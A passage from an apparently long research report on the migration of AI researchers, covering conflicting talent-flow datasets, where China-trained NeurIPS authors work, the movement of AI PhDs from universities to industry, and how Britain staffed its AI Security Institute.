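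Those falls are far smaller than Stanford's 80 per cent, but the figures can all be right, because BCG measures arrivals and Stanford's headline probably measures net flow. The figures also cover very different groups of people. Anyone with a PhD counts as "research talent", whether they are a historian or a machine-learning researcher. Anyone with at least one skill from a list that includes data science counts as "AI talent". By this definition, the number of AI workers who changed country in a single year is almost half the number of people in Zeki's dataset.

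BCG's results warrant some caution because it advises governments and companies on recruitment, and its report urges them to set up talent agencies and funds. It also changed its method between editions. The previous edition, with data to August 2025, found that AI workers were moving much more than in 2024 and that the United States was widening its lead, according to *Global Talent Mobility in 2025*, a Center for Global Development post by one of BCG's partners. The next edition added four months of data and reversed both findings. BCG warns that the editions are not directly comparable, so the slight fall in the American share of AI workers is weak evidence of a trend.

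The rankings disagree mostly because of these differences in what they measure. Canada has a net loss in Zeki's data and a net gain in LinkedIn's, which could both be true if it attracts engineers while losing researchers. In the BCG data, Canada fell from the top three destinations for graduates to seventh. That ranking depends on each country's share of the world's arrivals, so a country can fall in the ranking and still gain people overall. Germany has a small net loss of researchers in Zeki's data but has risen to third as a destination for PhD holders.

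The sources are also not fully independent. The consultancy and Interface both use data from Revelio Labs, a workforce data company that relies partly on LinkedIn profiles. Interface finds that more AI workers now move from the United States to Europe than the other way. Revelio Labs' *From Silicon Valley to the Seine* (2026) describes the same reversal for technology workers in general, but adds that moves in both directions have fallen since 2023. Europe's lead is very small, according to Science|Business' *Germany, Netherlands and Italy gain AI researchers, France loses out* (2026).

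Some other results from this data are hard to believe. They show that in one year the number of AI researchers and engineers grew by 117 per cent in Italy and fell by 45 per cent in France. Migration alone could hardly cause such changes, and Science|Business notes that changes in method may explain some of them. Interface also finds that the share of the American AI workforce with an Indian first degree rose from 15.6 to 19.0 per cent between 2024 and 2025. If that is even roughly right, Indian arrivals cannot have come close to stopping.

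### Why the gain has shrunk

In September 2025 the Trump administration announced an extra $100,000 fee on the H-1B, the main visa that American employers use to bring in skilled foreign workers. This change has had the most attention, but it came too late to explain most of the decline. American net flow had been falling since 2022, and Zeki's data end in 2025, so the fee can have affected only the last few months. Interface's data end in the month of the announcement.

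The fee may still matter a good deal from 2026 onwards, especially to employers with small budgets. A company that offers a star researcher millions of dollars can easily afford it, but $100,000 may be more than a university group or small non-profit pays a junior researcher in a year.

Restrictions on students could have a larger effect in the long run. The administration stopped issuing student and exchange visas to nationals of certain countries. It also proposed fixed limits on how long foreign students may stay, which would block the route by which many of them work for up to 36 months after graduating. Arrivals of Indian students fell by 46 per cent in a year, according to Interface. Many of these students would have joined the American AI workforce only after several years of study, so the loss will take time to affect the size of that workforce. If Zeki's data misses students, the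 loss may never appear in the net flow.

Cuts to research funding give scientists already in the United States a reason to leave. Shaping Tomorrow's *From Warning to Outflow* (2026) cites a survey by the news outlet STAT of 989 researchers funded by the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research. In that survey, 13 per cent said their labs had already lost people to other countries. These are mostly biomedical scientists, and AI researchers have far more opportunities in industry, so the figure may not apply to them.

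Other governments have stepped up their efforts to recruit researchers. The European Commission counted 101 national and regional schemes to attract researchers by January 2026, up from 65 in May 2025, with nearly €900 million in funding. Canada is spending C$1.7 billion to recruit more than 1,000 researchers. France has made 46 awards, 41 to people who had been at American institutions. The schemes cover every field of research, but they could still visibly affect net flows of AI researchers because those flows are so small. If a tenth of Canada's 1,000 recruits were AI researchers from abroad, they would more than replace its net loss of AI researchers in 2025.

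The job market probably explains much of the earlier decline. American technology companies hired heavily during the pandemic and then cut back. Europe had a similar slump, with its net gain of technology workers halving from 52,000 in 2022 to 26,000 in 2024, according to figures from the investment firm Atomico reported by Sifted (2025). The fall began in 2022 on both sides of the Atlantic, so American immigration policy in 2025 cannot have caused it.

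Policy is a more likely cause of the further drop in 2025, when migration of all kinds to the United States fell sharply. Fortune (2026) cites estimates from the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, that net migration was close to zero or negative that year, for the first time in at least half a century. People may also have reacted before the rules changed. Researchers at Interface interviewed technology workers who were asking for transfers to European offices because they worried about where American immigration policy was heading. No one has yet separated the effects of visas, funding, foreign offers and weak hiring on AI researchers.

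### What this says about safety specialists

None of these datasets reports on AI safety specialists separately. The AI Index breaks down Zeki's population by specialisation, but it discusses fields such as healthcare, computer vision and software engineering. The closest to AI safety is "security, privacy, and cryptography", which includes many people who have never worked on advanced AI.

The safety field is also too small to affect the totals. McAleese counted 255 technical full-time equivalents at the larger American safety organisations, about 0.1 per cent of Zeki's American stock. If 50 people left London for San Francisco in one year, Britain's net gain would drop from 62 to 12, and its monthly figure from 5.2 to 1.0. The chart would show a modest decline, but not that Britain had lost the equivalent of UK AISI's entire technical staff, by McAleese's count.

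Government testers may be missing from the data. Zeki says it covers people working in companies and academic institutions, although it also claims to track moves into government. It finds people through their published work, and staff who write confidential test reports may not publish any.

General migration data are more useful for understanding the pressures on safety researchers. A safety researcher from Bengaluru needs the same visa as any other machine-learning engineer. The new visa fee may be a greater obstacle in safety, because non-profits employ 42 per cent of the technical staff in McAleese's count and may find it harder to pay. But safety jobs are concentrated in the Bay Area and London, so a specialist who gives up on California has fewer places to go than a computer-vision engineer.

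A direct count would be far more informative and should be feasible. McAleese's tables cover only about 600 technical staff, so a small team could look up each person's last few jobs by hand.

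## Where do researchers trained in China work now?

Most researchers trained in China now work there. In 2019, more than half of the leading AI researchers with a first degree from a Chinese university were working or studying at American institutions. By 2025, nearly 70 per cent were in China. The evidence for this change comes from the author lists of research papers, especially those at NeurIPS, a leading annual machine-learning conference. The AI Index's migration data can't show it, because Zeki, which supplies the data, tracks only people outside China.

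### Counting authors at NeurIPS

The Paulson Institute, a think tank in Chicago, produced the best-known count, the Global AI Talent Tracker. According to MacroPolo's *Methodology for Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0*, the institute's researchers randomly sampled 175 accepted NeurIPS papers with 675 authors from 2019, and 186 with 867 authors from 2022. They then searched LinkedIn, personal websites and other public pages to find where each author had studied and worked. NeurIPS accepted 22 per cent of submissions in 2019 and 26 per cent in 2022, so MacroPolo treats NeurIPS authors as roughly the top fifth of AI researchers.

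The tracker uses the country of a person's first degree as a proxy for origin. Someone who grew up in Shanghai but earned a first degree at Berkeley counts as American, and a Malaysian whose first degree is from Tsinghua University in Beijing counts as Chinese. "China-trained" below means having a first degree from a Chinese university, whatever the person's citizenship. In this data, China includes Hong Kong.

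MacroPolo gives a margin of error of 7 percentage points. A random sample of 867 people would have a margin of about 3 points, but co-authors often share an employer, so MacroPolo's sample behaves more like 186 independent observations. Differences of a few points between years or countries could be due to chance.

In *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?*, Sheehan and Zhuang (2025) break down the 2019 results. Sheehan helped write the original study and now works at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. In 2019, 29 per cent of the authors were China-trained, 20 per cent had first degrees from the United States and 17 per cent from Europe. Of all the authors, 59 per cent were at American institutions and 11 per cent at Chinese ones. Of the China-trained authors, 56 per cent were at American institutions and 37 per cent at Chinese ones.

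By 2022, the share of authors trained in China had risen to 47 per cent, according to MacroPolo's *The Global AI Talent Tracker 2.0* (2023). That year, 28 per cent of all authors were at Chinese institutions and 42 per cent at American ones. Researchers from other countries were also moving less. Across the whole sample, 42 per cent worked outside their country of origin, down from 55 per cent in 2019. The United States was still well ahead among researchers whose papers were chosen for oral presentation, a group MacroPolo treats as the top 2 per cent.

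The tracker doesn't report what share of China-trained researchers worked in each country in 2022, but its other results allow an estimate. According to Nikkei Asia's *Chinese AI researchers in US torn between promise, politics*, the same study found that 38 per cent of top researchers at American organisations had graduated from Chinese universities. Since 42 per cent of all authors worked at those organisations, about 16 per cent of all authors were China-trained and working in the United States. That is about a third of the China-trained total, down from 56 per cent three years earlier.

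The Economist's similar analysis of the 2025 conference found that half of the researchers began their careers in China, up from 29 per cent in 2019, according to City AM's *China overtakes UK in AI talent race*. The 2019 figure matches the tracker's, so The Economist presumably also counted first degrees. Nearly 70 per cent of the China-trained researchers had stayed in China, and about three-fifths had continued their studies there. Nine of the ten universities that produced the most authors were Chinese.

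| Measure | 2019 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors with a first degree from China | 29% | 47% | about 50% |
| Authors working in China | 11% | 28% | about 37% |
| China-trained authors working in China | 37% | up to 60% | nearly 70% |

The 60 per cent in the table is an upper limit, because it is based on the assumption that everyone working in China in 2022 also took their first degree there.

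This does not mean that China-trained researchers have been leaving the United States in large numbers. Those based in the United States made up about 16 per cent of all NeurIPS authors in both 2019 and 2022, while accepted papers rose from 1,428 to 2,671. In 2025 there were 5,290 accepted papers, and China-trained researchers working anywhere outside China made up about 15 per cent of authors, down from 18 per cent in 2019. If the number of authors grew in line with the number of papers, about three times as many of these authors were working abroad in 2025 as in 2019. Some of that increase may only reflect a larger conference accepting researchers who would not have got in when it was smaller. But the main change is that the number of researchers in China grew even faster.

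The most recent figures come from Carnegie China, the Carnegie Endowment's centre for research on China. In 2022, China had 27.1 per cent of top AI researchers and the United States had 46.4 per cent, according to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*. By 2025, China led by 40.6 per cent to 34.2 per cent. *China overtakes the US in elite AI talent, Carnegie China finds* (Stan, 2026) reports that Peking and Tsinghua universities top the ranking of employers and that Oxford and ETH Zurich have dropped out of the top group.

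Very little of China's growth comes from immigration. If half of the 2025 authors trained in China and 70 per cent of those stayed, then 35 per cent of all authors both trained and work in China, out of the 37 per cent who work there. The Straits Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026) reports that for every 30 Chinese researchers working on AI in the United States in 2025, only one researcher had gone the other way, despite a new Chinese visa for scientists and generous research grants.

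### Who stays and who goes back

Two recent studies seem to conflict on what happens to Chinese researchers who go to the United States. In the first, Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 China-trained researchers in the 2019 NeurIPS sample who were at American institutions and looked up where they worked in late 2025. Eighty-seven were still at American institutions, 10 had gone to Chinese companies or universities, and 3 had moved to other countries.

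The 87 consisted of 41 people at companies, 40 professors and 6 people still finishing doctorates or doing postdoctoral research. Of the ten who went to China, five became professors at leading universities, two took senior posts at large technology companies and two founded start-ups. One founder, Yang Zhilin, earned a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University and returned to start Moonshot AI, which develops the Kimi models.

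The other study covers DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI developers. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) traced the careers of the people named on the company's first five papers. Their June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford University, adds two papers and covers 356 people. Of the 271 with known affiliations, 145 (53.5 per cent) had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions. Among those who had moved between countries, 70.3 per cent ended up in China.

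Sheehan and Zhuang started with people who were in the United States in 2019 and asked where they went, while Zegart and Johnston started with contributors to DeepSeek's papers and asked where they had been before. Anyone who moved to California and stayed there was therefore very unlikely to appear in the DeepSeek sample.

For example, suppose that of 1,000 Chinese researchers in the United States, 870 stay, 100 return to China and 30 go elsewhere. A company in Hangzhou hires 20 of those who returned. A survey of its staff would show that everyone with American experience had gone back to China, although only one in ten of the original 1,000 had.

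The Hoover Institution nevertheless concludes from the DeepSeek data that the United States has a retention problem, because its institutions "train researchers who leave". The data can't support that conclusion without a count of those who stayed. The finding that people who had spent longer in the United States were no less likely to return has the same problem. It rests on 13 people with five or more years there, and the sample included only people who had joined a Chinese company's project.

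The figure of 70.3 per cent is oddly low for contributors to a company in China. Some may have left DeepSeek or worked with it from abroad, but errors in the data probably explain part of the gap. The career histories come from OpenAlex, a free database that builds author profiles by matching names on papers, so it can merge people who share a name. That could be why Zegart and Johnston list Pfizer, Amgen, Boston Children's Hospital and a cancer centre in Texas among the American employers of DeepSeek's researchers. One person who contributed to all of the first five papers appears to have moved from China to a drug-research firm in Britain and then to a university in Sydney.

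Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Accuracy Assessment of OpenAlex and Clarivate Scholar ID with an LLM-Assisted Benchmark*, checked OpenAlex profiles against a reference set of 900 scholars each from China, the United States and Europe. They found that OpenAlex's precision was "not high" in any of the three regions. Chinese names cause particular trouble, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which cites a single profile under the name Xiaohong Chen with 19,030 publications.

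The DeepSeek results also changed. In 2025, 14 of the 28 core contributors with known affiliations had worked only in China, but in the 2026 update the number was 10. The core group must be the same people, since it still had 31 members and anyone named on all seven papers was also named on the first five. Changes in the matching seem the more likely explanation, though four of them may have taken up posts or partnerships abroad within about a year.

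The sample also includes people who aren't researchers. One paper's contributor list includes 31 people who labelled data and 18 in business and compliance.

The main finding still looks sound. When OpenAlex merges the records of a DeepSeek engineer and a namesake at an American hospital, it adds a foreign job to a career that may have been spent entirely in China. Such errors lower the measured share of people who never left China, so the true share is probably above 53.5 per cent. China can therefore staff a leading AI developer largely with people who have never worked or studied abroad.

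The Carnegie study is evidence that most leading Chinese researchers who had reached the United States by 2019 were still there six years later, after the pandemic, the espionage prosecutions and much of the tightening of visas. Because the study covered only 100 people, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 80 to 93 per cent. It did not cover people who arrived later, who could easily behave differently because they have had less time to settle and face stricter visa rules. A Chinese doctoral student in Texas told Nikkei Asia that about 30 per cent of the AI researchers around them go back, though this is one person's impression.

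Both studies find signs that more Chinese researchers never go to the United States, the trend that matters most for future numbers. This fits the finding that three-fifths of the China-trained authors in 2025 had continued their studies in China. Ten years ago an ambitious graduate in Beijing had few chances to do frontier research without emigrating, but Sheehan told Nikkei Asia that there are now plenty. A study that followed everyone who finished a Chinese computer science degree in a given year, wherever they went next, would avoid the selection problem in both studies.

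### What author lists miss

Conference data cover only people who publish, and frontier developers publish less than they used to. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) finds that, at five AI conferences, the share of papers with an industry author has declined since peaking between 2018 and 2021. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) reports that the share of papers with industry funding has fallen 14 per cent since 2020. Both findings cover all companies, not just frontier developers, and the shares could also have fallen because universities publish more.

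Companies produced over 90 per cent of notable AI models in 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose basic facts such as the size of some of their largest systems. According to the newsletter ExoBrain, a Google DeepMind researcher told the Financial Times that the company would not now publish work like its papers on the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

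Author lists probably understate how many top researchers work in the United States. A researcher who leaves Stanford for a secretive team at OpenAI may disappear from the NeurIPS data while still working in California. Chinese developers have been more open. DeepSeek names nearly 200 people on some of its papers, and a team from Alibaba's Qwen project led one of the best papers at NeurIPS 2025.

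If Carnegie China's figures are based on published papers, as the earlier tracker's were, secrecy could explain China's lead in 2025. By a rough calculation, the two countries would be level that year if one in six top researchers in the United States had stopped publishing and none in China had. But secrecy is unlikely to explain the whole change since 2022, because about half of the top researchers in the United States would have had to stop publishing in three years.

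The method of counting papers also affects the ranking. The South China Morning Post's *'Basically a Chinese racket'* describes an analysis of the 2026 meeting of ICLR, another leading machine-learning conference. When every institution on a paper got full credit, mainland China had about 44 per cent of the top 50 institutions' total and the United States about 32 per cent. When institutions shared the credit for each paper, the two countries were almost equal, at 28.1 and 28.3 per cent. The second pair of figures probably also covers more institutions, so the counting method may not explain the whole difference.

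The next set of NeurIPS data will be harder to interpret. In March 2026 the conference announced that it would bar papers from any organisation under American sanctions. It withdrew the rule and apologised soon after a large Chinese professional federation called a boycott, Baptista reported for Reuters. Chinese bodies had already cancelled travel funding, and some scientists had refused to help with reviewing. According to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026), the effects outlasted the reversal. A fall in Chinese authors at the December 2026 conference could therefore reflect the boycott rather than any movement of researchers.

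### Hiring testers from this pool

Chinese oversight bodies can recruit from a large and growing pool of researchers if the government gives them the posts and the authority. Other governments will find it harder to learn what Chinese developers are doing. Sheehan and Zhuang point out that many American start-ups build on Kimi and other Chinese models that anyone can download. British and American institutes can test these models too, but only after release. The people who know how developers trained the models and what went wrong mostly live in China, and increasingly have no former colleagues in the West.

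In the United States, many people with the right skills may not be eligible for government work. Of the top researchers at American institutions in 2022, 38 per cent were trained in China and 37 per cent had an American first degree. Sheehan estimates that Chinese researchers do between a quarter and a third of all AI research in the United States.

OpenAI or Google can hire researchers trained in China if the researchers can get visas, but a government testing centre that needs staff with security clearance may have to turn many of them away. How many is unknown, because where someone took their first degree doesn't determine their citizenship. Someone who came to the United States from Tsinghua for a doctorate in 2010 may have been an American citizen for years, and the high retention rate in the 2019 group suggests that many others are in the same position.

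Some who are eligible may not want to apply. Sheehan and Zhuang cite a 2021 survey in which 42 per cent of university researchers who identified as Chinese said they felt racially profiled by the American government. Several high-profile prosecutions of Chinese researchers had collapsed by then, and engineers said customs officers had searched their phones and laptops.

A testing body could still use some of this expertise by separating its classified work from the rest. A professor who lacks clearance could design a test of whether a model deceives its users, or check a developer's published safety claims, without seeing classified files on biological weapons. Of the 87 researchers who stayed in the United States, 40 are professors who could do such work from their universities.

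## Why do AI researchers leave universities, and do any come back?

About two in three new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada go straight to a company. Companies can offer higher pay, far more computing power and access to the internals of models, which outsiders rarely get. Some researchers later leave the companies, a few of them in public protest, but there is little evidence that many return to universities. The loss of researchers from universities weakens public oversight, because universities train future evaluators and employ many of the experts who can criticise a developer without risking their jobs.

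### Where new PhDs go

By the early 2020s, companies were hiring most new AI PhDs. Houssard's *Towards Industrial Convergence* (2025), a study of how university and company researchers work, cites Ahmed, Wahed and Thompson (2023), who put the share going directly into industry at 70 per cent. It also cites Jurowetzki and colleagues, who found that a growing number of researchers, some of them senior, were moving from universities to companies.

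The newest figures are less one-sided. Stanford HAI counts new AI PhDs by the sector of their first job, using the Taulbee Survey, which covers computing departments in the United States and Canada each year. Each government figure below is the total minus the other two rows.

| First job | 2010 | 2022 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry | 76 (49%) | 280 (77%) | 288 (65%) |
| Academia | 72 (47%) | 79 (22%) | 145 (33%) |
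| Government | 6 (4%) | 3 (1%) | 9 (2%) |
| Total | 154 | 362 | 442 |

Between 2022 and 2024, the number of AI researchers entering industry barely changed, while the number entering academia almost doubled. According to Stanford HAI's summary, industry's share stayed flat, but its chart shows a fall of 12 percentage points. The report presents the change as evidence against an academic brain drain.

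That conclusion is too strong. The chart covers only first jobs, and many of the academic ones are probably temporary postdoctoral posts, which people often leave for a company two or three years later. Some graduates may also have stayed in universities because technology companies were hiring less.

For computing PhDs as a whole, much of the fall in industry's share has reversed. The Computing Research Association's *Doctoral Programs*, which reports the 2025 survey results, tracks 63 departments that respond every year. Industry's share of their American graduates fell from 63.1 per cent in 2022 to 54.8 per cent in 2024, then rose to 61.4 per cent in 2025. Academia's share fell from 40.1 to 33.1 per cent between 2024 and 2025. These figures include many people who don't work on AI. Across all the American departments that responded in 2025, 28 per cent of graduates had unknown destinations,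 so the true shares could be several points higher or lower.

Established professors seem to leave for companies less often than talk of an exodus suggests. The Computing Research Association's *Faculty Growth & Attrition* reports that 90 per cent of 109 departments lost at least one member of faculty in 2025, but most of the reported losses were retirements or moves to other universities. The survey covers whole departments, so AI groups could still be losing people to companies much faster than groups in databases or theory.

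The supply of new PhDs may soon shrink. The 63 departments awarded a record 1,351 computer science doctorates in 2025, 16 per cent more than the year before. But they enrolled 15 per cent fewer new doctoral students, and that smaller group will graduate around 2030.

### Pay

The Taulbee Survey also collects university salaries. The figures below come from the Computing Research Association's *Faculty Salaries* and were in effect on 10 July 2025, according to its *Taulbee Survey 2025*. American universities usually quote pay for a nine-month academic year, and many professors earn more over the summer from research grants. The last column therefore extends the same monthly rate to twelve months.

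| University post | Median pay, nine months | Same rate over twelve months |
|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral researcher | $67,000 | $89,000 |
| Assistant professor | $131,000 | $175,000 |
| Associate professor | $149,000 | $199,000 |
| Full professor | $204,000 | $272,000 |

The median salary for full professors of computer science is $230,000 at private universities and $201,000 at public ones. The survey calculates its percentiles from departmental averages for all of computing, so a few AI professors probably earn far more than the table shows.

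The survey doesn't cover companies or non-profits. Stanford HAI refers to "lucrative salaries" in industry but gives no amounts. Company researchers may also receive shares, which they keep only if they stay for a set time and whose value depends on how well the company does. A fair comparison with university pay would need salary and shares for similar jobs at frontier developers, and salaries at non-profits such as METR. Companies almost certainly pay more than universities, but these figures don't show how much more, or whether safety non-profits also do.

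Hiring results give some indirect evidence that universities struggle to compete. About a quarter of the tenure-track posts that departments tried to fill in 2025 stayed empty. Of the 98 departments with an unfilled post, 46 per cent said the main reason was that candidates had turned down their offers, while 21 per cent said they couldn't find a qualified candidate. But some candidates who declined may have gone to another university, or declined for reasons other than salary. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) likewise describes the evidence on demand for computing PhDs as mostly indirect, such as hiring success and changes in salaries.

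### Computing power and access to models

Universities have also fallen far behind industry in what they can build. Epoch AI, a research group, keeps a list of notable AI models, chosen for advancing the state of the art, historical importance or high citation counts. Of the 95 models it lists for 2025, 87 came from industry and one from academia, according to Stanford HAI. Five were joint projects between companies and universities, and two came from other organisations. Academics therefore still contribute to more than the one model credited to academia. Tsinghua University, for example, contributed to four of the 95.

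The main obstacle to building such models is the cost of computing. *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the US government allocated $1.5 billion to non-defence academic AI research, and Google spent as much on DeepMind alone. Testing models is cheaper than training them but can still exceed a university group's budget. The computing credits for the outside inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in cost about three times an assistant professor's academic-year salary. Even the academic leaderboard's comparison of nine models cost as much as employing a postdoctoral researcher for more than five months.

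Universities can still do some AI research without much computing power. Houssard points to teams that have reproduced companies' advances with limited resources, and a clever experiment on a small model can reveal something about large ones. But professors often can't test whether a result holds for frontier models.

Access to frontier models is a separate problem that a university can't solve by buying more chips. A professor with a large computing cluster could train a model from scratch or study one that anyone can download, but couldn't examine the internals of a closed model from OpenAI or Anthropic. In 2025, 45 of the 95 notable models were available through an API, a paid connection that lets outsiders send queries to the model. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 and made it fully open for 4. Stanford HAI warns that this makes it harder for outside researchers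 to reproduce results and check developers' safety claims. Unrestricted downloads were the second most common form of release, so universities have capable models to study, but these don't include most of the models that worry governments.

None of these sources has data from departing researchers on which of the three reasons mattered most, but the figures on first jobs provide a rough test. Companies already paid more than universities in 2010, when only half of new AI PhDs took jobs at companies. By 2022, more than three-quarters did. Computing power and model access changed greatly over those years, which suggests that they contributed to the rise. But pay for AI specialists probably rose too, so the effects are hard to separate.

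The fall after 2022 fits none of the three explanations. Frontier models kept getting more expensive to train, developers disclosed less about them, and companies competed hard for the best-known researchers, yet a smaller share of graduates went to industry. The number of vacancies probably explains part of this. Companies might offer a few top researchers very high pay while cutting the number of ordinary research jobs. A graduate who would have joined Google in 2021 might then take a postdoctoral position instead.

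The causes call for different remedies. A government could help by raising academic salaries or paying for a national computing cluster, but neither would give a professor access to a closed model. That requires the developer's consent or a law.

### What oversight loses

When professors leave, the most obvious loss is in doctoral training. The median department awards about 0.45 doctorates a year for each tenure-track professor, so a professor who leaves 20 years before retirement would have supervised about nine more doctoral students. The loss is smaller if the university finds a good replacement or colleagues take on the students.

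In 2024, nine of the 442 new AI PhDs in the table (about 2%) went straight into government, counting jobs at every kind of agency. At that rate, a professor's nine lost students would have included about 0.2 government recruits. Most people who join a public body with the skills to test a model do so later, after working at a company, university or non-profit. A government with urgent vacancies would therefore gain little from waiting for universities to produce more graduates. In the long run, though, every employer in the field draws on the same supply.

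Professors can also help a public body without joining its staff. A regulator with two machine-learning specialists could ask a panel of academics to read a developer's safety case, suggest missing tests or settle a technical dispute. This works only if enough professors understand current models and don't work for the companies involved. If a country's best interpretability researchers all join frontier developers, its regulator has to choose between a less expert panel and a less independent one.

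Job security matters most when a finding is unwelcome. A tenured professor who publishes evidence that a company's safeguards don't work keeps their salary and students. A company researcher with the same result may need their employer's permission to publish it. Tenure doesn't protect professors completely, because they might rely on the same company for research funding, computing credits or access to its models. Junior academics have even less protection, and a postdoctoral researcher on a two-year contract may be hoping for a job at the company.

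### Does industry narrow the research?

AI research has become more concentrated in certain topics since companies became dominant, but it isn't clear that companies caused this. *The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (Zhou, Pan and Ke, 2026) used a statistical model to sort 494,311 AI papers from 1990 to 2021 into 150 topics. Research was spreading more evenly across the topics until about 2012, then became more concentrated.

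Zhou and colleagues suggest that the cause was deep learning, the use of many-layered neural networks, which began to outperform other methods around that time. University researchers, like any others, had good reasons to switch to a method that worked. Companies may have sped up the change by paying for the data and chips that deep learning needs, but the turning point alone doesn't show how much.

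Other studies link the narrowing more directly to companies. Houssard cites work by Klinger and by Frank that finds AI research concentrates on fewer tasks and methods, especially when companies are involved. In a sample of 9,253 papers with published code, Houssard found that teams of academics and company researchers chose topics and ways of working closer to industry's. Their papers and code were also more successful. Companies may have pulled their academic partners towards commercial questions, or academics already interested in them may have been more likely to find company partners. Papers written only by academics still made up most of the literature, and they differed clearly from the company papers.

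*Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* argues that industry has already influenced which questions safety researchers study. This fits the earlier finding that companies' safety papers mostly cover testing and alignment, with little on policy or on what happens after release. A regulator needs both kinds of work, for example to find out whether a model can help someone build a weapon and how a chatbot affects teenagers who have used it every day for a year. A frontier developer has the data to answer the second question but may not want to publish the answer.

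On the other hand, companies arguably do much of the best safety research because they have the models. Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, worked at Google Brain and OpenAI before helping to found Anthropic. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) describes his research as the foundation of Anthropic's safety methods. Only the developer can provide the material needed to interpret a closed model or find out how it came to misbehave. A researcher who leaves a university for a frontier developer may therefore learn more about the risks and have a better chance of reducing them.

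This argument is strongest for work that needs a closed model's internals or training history. It is weaker for research on policy, on the effects of released products, or on general methods that a university can develop with a downloadable model. Even where company research is better, a government may see only what the company chooses to publish. It still needs outside experts to judge whether the published results support the company's claims.

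### Leaving the companies

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old Anthropic researcher, resigned publicly over the risks of AI. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. According to PBS, Coxon said that both companies cared more about beating each other and their foreign competitors than about safety. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but didn't call it fake.

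Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Coxon left two months before any of the Anthropic shares would have vested, or become Coxon's to keep. Giving up the shares makes the warning more credible, because Coxon no longer stood to gain from a higher valuation of Anthropic. But leaving can be expensive, and a colleague with the same worries and a mortgage might reasonably have stayed quiet for the two months until the shares vested.

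Several other researchers have resigned publicly over risk in recent years, with most of the criticism aimed at OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). Company researchers don't always have to resign before criticising their industry. Two current Anthropic employees publicly supported some of Coxon's claims, including Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's alignment science work. But agreeing that AI is dangerous, especially when the company's leaders say much the same, is easier than publishing evidence that the employer's latest product is unsafe.

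People who leave go in different directions. Coxon planned to quit the industry. PC Gamer reported that Mrinank Sharma, who led safety research at Anthropic, left to study poetry, while three others who had recently left the company appeared to be staying in or around the AI industry. Many former Google Brain researchers moved to other AI companies or founded their own. Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to found Character.AI and returned in 2024. But *Pathways to AGI*, which traces these careers, looks at how today's leading companies got their staff, so it would probably miss someone who left Google Brain to become a professor. The study of DeepSeek's contributors has the same selection problem.

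Larger datasets don't measure how many researchers return to universities either. *Faculty mobility reallocates research capacity within persistent institutional hierarchies* (2026) follows about 220,000 professors in all fields but stops tracking those who leave academia, so it would not count a professor who spent five years at Google and then came back as a return.

In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count only moves between firms, which leaves out moves to and from universities. They found that the top tenth of hiring firms took 73.0 per cent of the AI workers who changed firms in 2022, up from 55.8 per cent in 2010, although the firms in that top group change often. The data come from Revelio Labs' employment records, and a similar analysis that included universities could measure both how many researchers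 leave for firms and how many return.

University hiring figures can give a rough upper limit on how many experienced researchers return from companies to senior tenure-track posts. The 2025 salary survey includes 259 newly hired assistant professors, 34 associate professors and 23 full professors at American computing departments. The returning researchers would be among the 57 associate and full professors, some of whom must have come from other universities. In the same year, 935 new computing PhDs from American departments went into industry.

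Even if all 316 new professors had come from companies, they would have replaced only about a third of that number. The two figures come from slightly different sets of departments, and they exclude people who return as teaching staff, part-time researchers or visiting fellows. They also cover all of computing, so the number of AI researchers returning to senior posts must be smaller still. None of this evidence shows that enough researchers are returning to rebuild universities' expertise in frontier models.

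A small flow of researchers could still help a public testing body, which may need only a few dozen experienced people. Someone like Coxon has recent knowledge of how two frontier developers train their models, and has already given up the shares that would have created a conflict of interest. Such researchers may be easiest to recruit in the weeks after they resign, if a government can make an offer before they take another job or leave the field.

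## How did Britain staff its AI Security Institute?

Britain built a technical team of about 100 people in roughly two years by exempting UK AISI from several civil service rules. The institute pays specialists far more than the base salary for their grade, can appoint some of them without an open competition, and hires foreigners for technical jobs. Its staff have found flaws in unreleased models, and their research reaches the prime minister. But they can test a model before release only if the developer agrees, and in autumn 2026 they lost that early access for 17 days.

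### From taskforce to institute

UK AISI started in mid-2023 as the Frontier AI Taskforce, which first recruited well-known people. Within 11 weeks it had hired professors from Oxford and Cambridge and had an advisory board that included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, according to progress reports from the AI Security Institute. By late October it had also hired leaders from OpenAI and tripled the capacity of its research team. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November, when Britain hosted the first international AI safety summit.

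The well-known early recruits probably made later hiring easier. Between October 2023 and February 2024, the institute was joined by 23 researchers and began testing models before release. Its technical team grew past 30 people in May 2024. That month the institute announced that Jade Leung had become chief technology officer and that it would open an office in San Francisco, partly to recruit there. By August 2025 it was advertising for someone to help lead a "100-person technical team".

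Growth then seems to have slowed. In its annual report the following July, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT, 2026) said the institute had "over a 100 technical staff". Such round figures could hide ten or twenty extra people, but at the earlier rate the team would have added about 50 by then.

The institute's own figure for 2025 is twice McAleese's count of 50 technical FTEs. The institute may have included software and infrastructure engineers whom McAleese left out, and McAleese may also have missed people.

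### Paying above the grade

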